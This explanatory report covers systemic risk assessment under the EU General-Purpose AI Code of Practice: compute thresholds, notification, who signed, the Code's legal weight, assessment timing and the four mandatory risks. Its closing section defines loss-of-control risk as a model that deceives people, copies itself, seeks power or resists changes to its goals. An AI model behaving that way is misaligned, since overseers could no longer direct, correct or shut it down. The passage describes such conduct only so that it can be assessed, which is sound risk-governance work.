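# Systemic risk assessment under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

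## What is the Code of Practice, and which AI models does its safety chapter cover?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies developing AI models can sign and follow to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The final text, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced of these, which the Act classifies as models with "systemic risk". The Act requires the companies behind those models to assess and reduce that risk but contains very little on how to do so, so the chapter provides a method.

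### General-purpose AI models and systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. It distinguishes the model from an "AI system", which is the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot. The safety chapter covers models, but a company assessing one must also consider the software that will foreseeably surround it.

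Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, and the total number used in training is the usual measure of "training compute". A model above this threshold may still fall outside the definition if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model may meet the definition even if it is below the threshold.

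The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. Article 2 of the AI Act still covers providers based outside the EU after the amendments of July 2026, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

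The duties in Article 55 of the Act depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

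The European Commission has described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. What counts as a systemic risk therefore changes as the technology advances. On a strict reading, the definition also excludes any harm that a small, cheap model could equally cause, because that harm is not specific to advanced capabilities.

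### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A regulator cannot easily compare every model with the best in the world, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a general-purpose model.

A worked case gives a sense of the size. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so:

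6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the model would have passed it about a quarter of the way through its training data. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Meta used, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. One chip would need about 790 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

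Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, from twelve developers, and another 22 that it thinks fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. The count is worldwide and includes models whether or not they are on sale in the EU. Many developers do not disclose their compute, and where Epoch AI had to infer it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It used such scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus's compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could mean the model is below the threshold.

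Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027. That is its median scenario; the conservative one has 10 models and the aggressive one 80. Only two models on the list of 33 have a compute estimate that high. Together, these figures suggest that well over fifty models now pass 10^25, though this is a rough inference.

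The definition shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold is fixed. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so it is still above the threshold even though it is no longer among the most advanced models. Epoch AI concludes that with any rule of this kind, regulators must either handle a fast-growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

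### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start well before training ends. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's recitals, training a large model takes considerable planning, so a provider should know in advance that it will pass the threshold.

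With the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, for instance because it lags well behind the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so filing a weak case does not delay them.

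A dangerous model can also fall below the compute threshold, since better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used under 10^25 operations, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It uses the criteria in an annex to the Act. It can also designate a model if the provider was required to notify it about the model and did not. A provider that disagrees with a designation under the annex can request a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

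The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and it receives the documents that the chapter requires. In law, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. As the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to back these with formal powers, including fines.

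The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent AI experts, advises the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The panel cannot designate a model itself, but it can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that may lead the Commission to do so.

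### The four duties in Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source providers can escape some of this, but not if their model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) adds four duties. The provider must:

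- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
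- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

This list leaves out almost nothing from the original, which is about 120 words long. The four duties don't specify which risks to test for, which protocol to use, what level of risk is too high, or whether the company may judge that level for itself. One company might take "without undue delay" to mean a day and another a month. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

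### The Code's three chapters and ten commitments

The Code spells out these duties, and the ones that bind all providers, in more detail. Two of its chapters, Transparency and Copyright, have little to do with systemic risk. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Transparency chapter centres on a standard form in which a provider records details such as a model's technical specifications, training data and energy use. The Copyright chapter covers matters such as how a provider's web crawlers must treat sites that reserve their rights.

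Nine experts who chaired three of the Code's working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Its commitments fill about twenty pages, excluding the glossary and appendices, and add detail to the Act. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets a two-day limit for a first report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The document also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

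| Commitment | What the signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a standing document on how the company manages systemic risk |
| 2. Systemic risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model poses and describe how each could come about |
| 3. Systemic risk analysis | Test the model, gather other evidence, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is |
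| 4. Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Build in protections, such as filters on what the model takes in and puts out, that withstand attempts to break them |
| 6. Security mitigations | Guard the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Safety and Security Model Reports | Send the AI Office a report on the model that justifies the decision to proceed |
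| 8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Decide who in the company answers for systemic risk, and give them the means to do it |
| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them within fixed deadlines |
| 10. Additional documentation and transparency | Keep records for the AI Office, and publish summaries where necessary |

Commitments 2, 3 and 4 are the core of risk assessment. Every signatory must apply them to at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Commitments 5 and 6 provide remedies when a risk is too high. Commitment 6 requires protection against theft, but exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

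Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk within the company into four roles, and the chapter describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles systemic risk. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also be in charge of research or products. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement is adequate.

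The commitment's wording is detailed but still leaves questions open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret this commitment alone, and it includes a checklist for the four roles.

### The Framework and the Model Report

The chapter relies mainly on two documents with easily confused names. One, the Safety and Security Framework, is the company's standing policy for all of its models with systemic risk. It sets out when the company will test, which capability levels it treats as warning lines, what protections a model needs at each level, who is responsible, and how the policy gets updated. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will build a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached.

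The Safety and Security Model Report covers a single model. It sets out what the company found when it applied the Framework to that model, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Suppose a company's Framework requires specific safeguards for any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. In the Model Report for a new release, the company would give test results showing whether the model could provide that help, describe the safeguards in place, and argue that they are sufficient. It would also state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold.

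The AI Office receives both documents, so it can check a provider's conduct on one model against the provider's policy for all its models. Each model normally has its own Model Report, but a provider may cover several models in one report if readers could not understand one model's risk assessment without referring to the others.

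## Who has signed the Code, and what does signing change in law?

Signing the Code is voluntary. Most large Western developers have signed it, but Meta has refused, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing gives a company an officially recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the AI Office supervises it differently as a result. Signing does not protect a company from a finding that it broke the Act, and a company that refuses to sign still has all four duties in Article 55.

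### The signatories

Any company that provides a general-purpose model, or might do so in future, can sign. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission set no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, with xAI in a separate note. The table shows the signing status of the best-known developers of large models on that date.

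| Developer | Position on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed the Code |
| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Not on the list; announced its refusal in July 2025 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not on the list |

The other fifteen signatories are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Some of these may have no obligations under the safety chapter. A company that has no model with systemic risk, and plans none, can choose whether to sign that chapter. If it signs, it must specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The Commission's list does not show which companies chose to sign the chapter, so "21 signatories" overstates the number of companies carrying out systemic risk assessments.

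The list has also become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. By 17 April 2026, the Commission's list had 28 names plus xAI. By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, it had the present 21 plus xAI. Eight names, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission's page gives no reason for the changes. None of the eight is a known developer of very large models, so the change probably matters little for systemic risk.

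### How the Code got its legal status

Article 55(2) of the Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it meets the four duties, until a harmonised standard is available. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes written. It also requires the AI Office and the AI Board, an advisory body of EU member states, to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result.

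*Article 56* required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules instead. Those rules would have applied to every provider, according to guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025. The Code appeared on 10 July, more than two months late. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *EU AI Act* that the Commission and the AI Board both endorsed it on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply.

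This endorsement, called an adequacy assessment, is a judgement on the Code's text, not on any company. It means that a company that carries out the commitments would be doing the kinds of things that Articles 53 and 55 require. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, notes that the Commission's finding also left the Code open to later monitoring and adaptation.

As adopted, the Act (European Union, 2024) also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply a law. The Commission still describes the Code as a voluntary tool.

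### Evidence of compliance and presumption of conformity

Under the Act, providers that follow harmonised standards get a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that they meet the corresponding requirements. The same is true of "common specifications", which the Commission may adopt itself if satisfactory standards do not arrive in time. A code of practice does not create this presumption, though people often think the Code does. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

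A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. When a company complies with one, the regulator must presume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers, and has to show why if it disagrees. The Commission states in its guidelines that a company gets this presumption by complying with a harmonised standard, but not by adhering to a code. It calls the Code a temporary tool for use until standards are ready.

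Following the Code is therefore evidence that the AI Office weighs along with whatever else it knows about the model, but it is not conclusive, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's first objective. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as only signalling an intention to adhere, so a company could sign the Code and fail to carry it out. A company could also carry out every commitment and still, in the AI Office's view, fail to assess or reduce a systemic risk adequately.

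The chapter's rules on interpretation make the second outcome more likely than an ordinary checklist would. Signatories accept that every measure must be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and in line with any guidance from the AI Office. A company that ran a weak test could not easily defend it by saying it met the letter of a measure.

A signatory has a good idea of what the AI Office will look at, but no guarantee of what it will conclude. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code does not provide legal certainty, while the Commission promises signatories "more legal certainty" than they would get by other methods. Both statements can be true, because the Commission's is only a comparison.

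### What a signatory gains

The main benefit of signing is more predictable supervision. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, so the AI Office and the company both know what the Office will mainly check.

The European Commission also promised signatories leniency for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. If a signatory had not yet fully implemented the Code, the Commission would treat it as acting in good faith and would not reproach it for violating the Act.

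The third benefit is a possible reduction in fines. Under the guidelines, when the Commission sets a fine, it may treat commitments that the company has implemented as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. Signing the Code is not enough on its own. When the first list came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That is a reasonable forecast, but the Commission has not said how large any reduction would be.

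Suppose a signatory, Company A, is about to release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It sends its Framework and Model Report to the AI Office, which compares them with the ten commitments and finds that Company A tested the model's hacking abilities far less thoroughly than the chapter requires. This shortfall does not in itself break the law, because the Code is not binding. But Company A can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it evaluated the model properly, so it has to run better tests or justify the ones it ran in some other way. If it does neither, the AI Office can pursue it for breaching Article 55.

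Suppose instead that Company A did everything in the chapter, but criminals still used the model in a major cyberattack. The attack alone would not prove a breach. The AI Office could still examine whether the company's safeguards were good enough under Article 55, and its record of following the Code would be strong evidence in its favour. If the Commission found a breach, the company could ask for a lower fine.

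### What a non-signatory must do instead

A company that does not sign must show that it complies through "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the company files this report through EU SEND, the secure platform that signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports.

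The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. Suppose that Company B has a similar model and has not signed. Part of its gap analysis might look like this:

| The chapter's requirement | What Company B does | What Company B has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation | Assesses the other three, but not manipulation | Its model poses no manipulation risk that meets the Act's definition of systemic risk |
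| Make a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | Reports within four days | Four days is still "without undue delay" |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report before release | Sends its published safety report with a confidential annex | These documents contain the evidence needed to judge the model |

Company B might win all three arguments. According to the chapter, other methods can achieve equal or better safety. But Company B has to make each argument itself, whereas Company A can cite a text that the Commission has found adequate.

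The Commission warns that non-signatories such as Company B may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, throughout each model's life. It explains that the AI Office will understand less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. This could be a considerable burden for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

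xAI has to work in both ways at once. It can use the safety chapter as Company A does, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Opting out of a chapter forfeits the Code's benefits for that chapter only.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese developers in the table above, are in Company B's position if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. As providers from outside the EU, they would also have to appoint an authorised representative there. Both have released many models for anyone to download, but an open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Their absence from the list does not show that they are breaking the law. The list also does not show whether they, or Meta, have sent the AI Office an account of how they comply, since non-signatories file these reports confidentially.

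In practice, the Code has become a reference point even for companies that rejected it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as showing that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so this reading is informed but not official. It goes a little further than the Act, which requires non-signatories to comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the Code's chapters.

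### Why companies signed or refused

Some of the companies that agreed to sign also criticised the Code. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, and said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google also agreed to sign, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions overreached.

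The safety chapter probably required less new work from these companies than it would from a newcomer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the chapter's Framework resembles them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, shortly before enforcement began.

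According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. No company was legally forced to sign, as Meta's refusal shows, but the prospect of closer scrutiny puts some pressure on companies that don't.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. His main reasons were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also predicted that the Code would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. He objected to the Code as a whole and did not list the measures he had in mind.

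The first reason, legal uncertainty, is hard to accept as a case for refusing to sign. The Code does leave uncertainty, but a company that doesn't sign has to defend its own methods against the same briefly worded duties in the AI Act, with less idea of what the AI Office will accept.

The second, more serious reason is that the chapter calls for several things Article 55 does not mention: a Framework, a Model Report, a forecast of when the company will reach the next level of risk, and the promotion of a "healthy risk culture". On the wording alone, Kaplan was right that the Code contains things the Act does not spell out.

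The European Commission replies that the Code "does not impose obligations" and is guidance on meeting existing duties, without adding to or extending them. This is formally correct, since nobody can be fined for breaking the Code as such. Under the Act, codes were also plainly meant to add detail. Article 56 says that they should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, including documentation, and provides for participants to report to the AI Office on how they implement their commitments. The chapter cites this provision, alongside Article 55, as the legal basis for the Framework.

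But that provision concerns companies that take part in a code, which gives Meta a better argument than the one Kaplan made. A non-signatory can say that it owes the AI Office proof of compliance with Article 55, but not a Framework or a Model Report in the Code's format. The Commission's guidelines are consistent with this, because they offer the gap analysis only as an example and are not legally binding. If the AI Office began to presume that every gap is a breach, the Code would be close to compulsory, and the Commission's reply would no longer be convincing. It is for the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can review any fine the Commission imposes, to decide whether Article 55 requires as much as the chapter does.

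## When must a provider assess a model, and what triggers a new assessment?

A signatory must keep assessing a model from the start of training for as long as the model is in use, but not every assessment has to be equally thorough. During development, quick tests are enough unless they reveal something worrying. Before release, the signatory must carry out a full assessment, and it must revisit that assessment whenever it has good reason to doubt the conclusion. For its most capable models, it must normally also revisit the assessment every six months.

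The exact deadlines come from the chapter, so they apply only to signatories. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret Article 55 as requiring continuous assessment from every provider of a model with systemic risk. They suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. A non-signatory that tested its model once, just before release, would therefore struggle to show that it complies.

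### What counts as the same model

In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers often compress models, merge them or train one on another's output, which makes it hard to distinguish one model from another.

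If a company releases three versions built on one pre-training run, the Commission would count them as one model, which the company placed on the market when it released the first version. The second and third versions fall under the rules on changes and updates.

### During development

The Commission expects a provider to estimate its training compute to within 30% before the pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, because further training could take the model over the threshold.

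The company must also confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. Confirming it means obtaining whatever approvals the company's own governance rules require. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The Framework must list the company's "trigger points", the moments at which it will run a lighter-touch evaluation. The company chooses these points itself but has to justify them. Samwald and colleagues suggest six ways to define them, illustrated here with invented examples:

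- **Time:** every six weeks.
- **Training compute:** each time the total doubles.
- **Development stage:** at the end of pre-training.
- **User access:** before a new group of staff or customers can use the model.
- **Inference compute:** before the model gets more computing power to work out its answers.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the model's surroundings allow it to do: before it gets a tool such as a web browser.

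A lighter-touch evaluation is meant to give early warning and can be a set of automated tasks. It does not have to meet the quality rules in the chapter's Appendix 3, which govern the tests in a full assessment. If the results are worrying, the company must test more widely or in more depth, or go straight to a full assessment.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from a non-profit that tests AI models, sets trigger points at each doubling of "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after each phase of post-training. It also sets them before the model gets new tools, before new teams get access to it, and before the company uses it to run significant internal operations.

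Testing at each doubling of training compute is convenient, but it leaves long gaps late in training. If a run uses 8 × 10^25 operations and the first test comes at 10^25, the next three come at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25, so half of the training takes place between the last two tests. A company that wanted earlier warning could add a trigger point based on time. METR leaves the justification for the trigger points blank for each company to fill in, and the AI Office could use that justification to question a schedule that looks too sparse.

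### The full assessment before release

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. The Code requires the provider to complete this process before placing the model on the market, although what the Act itself requires for unreleased models is disputed. The provider can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so it can do much of the work during development.

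The provider must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model. The chapter sets no waiting period for the office to read the report before release, so the office may receive it on the day of release.

The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case, the company must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. The company does not get more time to assess the model.

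### What reopens an assessment

After release, the company must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Each update requires a full assessment, though the company can again reuse the parts that still hold. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the company listed in the Model Report as defeating its argument has come about.
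2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances have changed materially, or will do so.
3. The way people use the model, or build it into other products, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred involving the model or a similar one.
5. Developments elsewhere suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or have materially improved the methods for testing models.

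The last two can apply even if the model hasn't changed. An accident with a competitor's similar model could trigger a new assessment, and so could a new testing method that reveals abilities the old method missed.

The chapter sets no fixed deadline for completing these updates. The company should finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update, and then has five business days from confirming the update to share it with the AI Office. By contrast, a company must report a serious incident within days, so the AI Office might learn of an incident long before it receives a new account of whether the model is safe enough.

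### Six-monthly and yearly reviews

If a model is among a company's own most capable models on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, even when nothing has undermined the company's argument. The chapter does not specify how many models count as "most capable", so a company with several strong models may have to update more than one report.

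There are three exceptions. The company can skip the update if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

Under the first exception, a company doesn't have to reassess an unchanged model unless one of the five grounds applies. Under the second, it doesn't have to reassess a model that it is about to surpass with a new one. The chapter doesn't cover delays to the new model, but the company presumably couldn't keep relying on the exception once it no longer met the condition.

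The company must also review its Framework every 12 months, counting from when it places the model on the market. It must check whether the Framework suits how it develops and releases models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. It must also record any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them, and plan how to fix problems that could recur.

The company must review the Framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds include a major change in how the company develops models, or an incident suggesting that one of its models poses unacceptable risks. A single incident can therefore trigger a review of both the Model Report and the Framework.

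If the company then updates the Framework, it must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update, with a log of what changed and why. The Code does not require the company to send the review itself, which records the company's own lapses, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

### A calendar for an invented model

Suppose a signatory is planning Alder, its first model with systemic risk. On 1 March 2027, before pre-training starts, it estimates that Alder will use 4 × 10^25 operations. It plans to release the model on 1 September.

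| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| By 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission |
| By 12 April 2027 | Confirm the Framework, if it notified on 15 March |
| By 19 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the Framework, if it confirmed it on 12 April |
| During development | Run lighter-touch evaluations at its trigger points |
| Before 1 September 2027 | Complete the full assessment |
| 1 September 2027 | Release Alder and give the AI Office the Model Report |
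| By 22 September 2027 | Deliver the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts an interim one |
| By 1 March 2028 | Provide an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| By 1 September 2028 | Review the Framework |

The Framework is due more than four months before release because the deadline runs from notification. If the company notified on 1 March instead, it would have to confirm the Framework by 29 March. It must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release. That rule doesn't change the deadline here, but it would for a company that discovered late that its model had passed the threshold. If that company notified on 1 August and wanted to release on 20 August, it would have to confirm its Framework by 6 August.

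The date of 1 March 2028 assumes the six months run from release. If Alder's full report arrived on 22 September, the company might argue that the next one wasn't due until 22 March. The chapter doesn't settle this, so the earlier date is safer.

### Changes that a company must assess before release

The chapter has a stricter rule for deliberate changes to a model than for incidents, because the company chooses when to make them. If such a change triggers an update to the Model Report, the company must finish both the full assessment and the update before it makes the change available on the market. The rule covers only changes that materially undermine the argument in the existing report.

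**More post-training.** Suppose that in November 2027 the company trains Alder further to improve its programming. A quick test shows that Alder now solves 55% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 30% at release. If the Model Report gave 45% as the score at which the company's argument would fail, the company must complete a full assessment before releasing the new version. It could reuse its results on biological weapons if the extra training had not affected them.

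If the score had risen only to 32%, and nothing else relevant had changed, the old argument would probably still hold. Small gains still add up, because the company has to compare each new version with the argument in its latest Model Report, not just with the previous version.

**A new tool.** The company now wants to let Alder operate a web browser. Alder's parameters would stay the same, but the company could not easily argue that the model is unchanged, because Samwald and colleagues give access to additional tools as an example of how a model's capabilities or affordances can change. If the browser would let Alder carry out much more of a cyberattack by itself, the company has to assess that risk before users get access.

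If a customer connects Alder to its own browser, the stricter rule doesn't apply, because the company has not deliberately changed anything. The new use could still be a reason to update the Model Report within a reasonable time after the company learns of it.

**A larger inference budget.** Suppose the company tested Alder with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task and now wants to offer a million. More reasoning can help Alder solve harder problems, so the old results may understate what it can do. The company should first test Alder at the new limit. If the improvement undermines the company's argument, the company must complete a full assessment before offering the larger budget.

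If the company had already tested Alder with a million tokens before the original release, it might not need to redo anything. This gives companies a good reason to test a model with more computing power and more tools than users will get at first. If only the company's own staff used the larger token budget, the change would not be "available on the market", so the stricter rule would not apply, but the general duty to update the report within a reasonable time still would.

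This kind of update probably also restarts the six-month period, since it contains the same information as a routine one. If the company delivered an updated report on 15 November 2027, the next would be due by 15 May 2028.

### Models released before 2 August 2025

Providers of these models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed some deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but not this one.

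According to the European Commission, the transition period covers these older models throughout their lifecycle. Because the Commission defines a model broadly, the period seems to cover later versions built on the same pre-training run too. If a company first released a model in June 2025 and a further-trained version in March 2027, the company would have until August 2027 to bring both into compliance. A model from a new pre-training run would get no extra time, even if it were less capable.

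The chapter's usual deadlines run from notification and release, so they do not suit a model that has already been on the market for two years, and there is no separate schedule for older models. The safest course for a signatory is to notify the Commission, confirm its Framework, complete a full assessment and deliver the Model Report by 2 August 2027.

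## How does a provider identify risks and model how they could happen?

A signatory must include the four specified risks in its list of systemic risks, whatever the model. It must also look for other risks through an open-ended process, and it makes the final choice of which to add. For each risk on the list, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and models the steps that lead from the AI model to the harm. Leaving a risk off the list has large consequences because the tests and safeguards that follow cover only the listed risks.

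### The four specified risks

Samwald and colleagues define the four risks in Appendix 1.4 of the chapter. In plain words, they are:

- **CBRN:** The model helps to bring about an attack or accident involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This includes making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or use, or making them much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. Possible causes include a model that deceives people, copies itself, seeks power, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own.
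- **Cyber offence:** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. It might find flaws in software, write the code to exploit them, or let attackers hit many more targets.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model enables someone to strategically distort what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition pays particular attention to long conversations and to people who cannot tell that something is influencing them.

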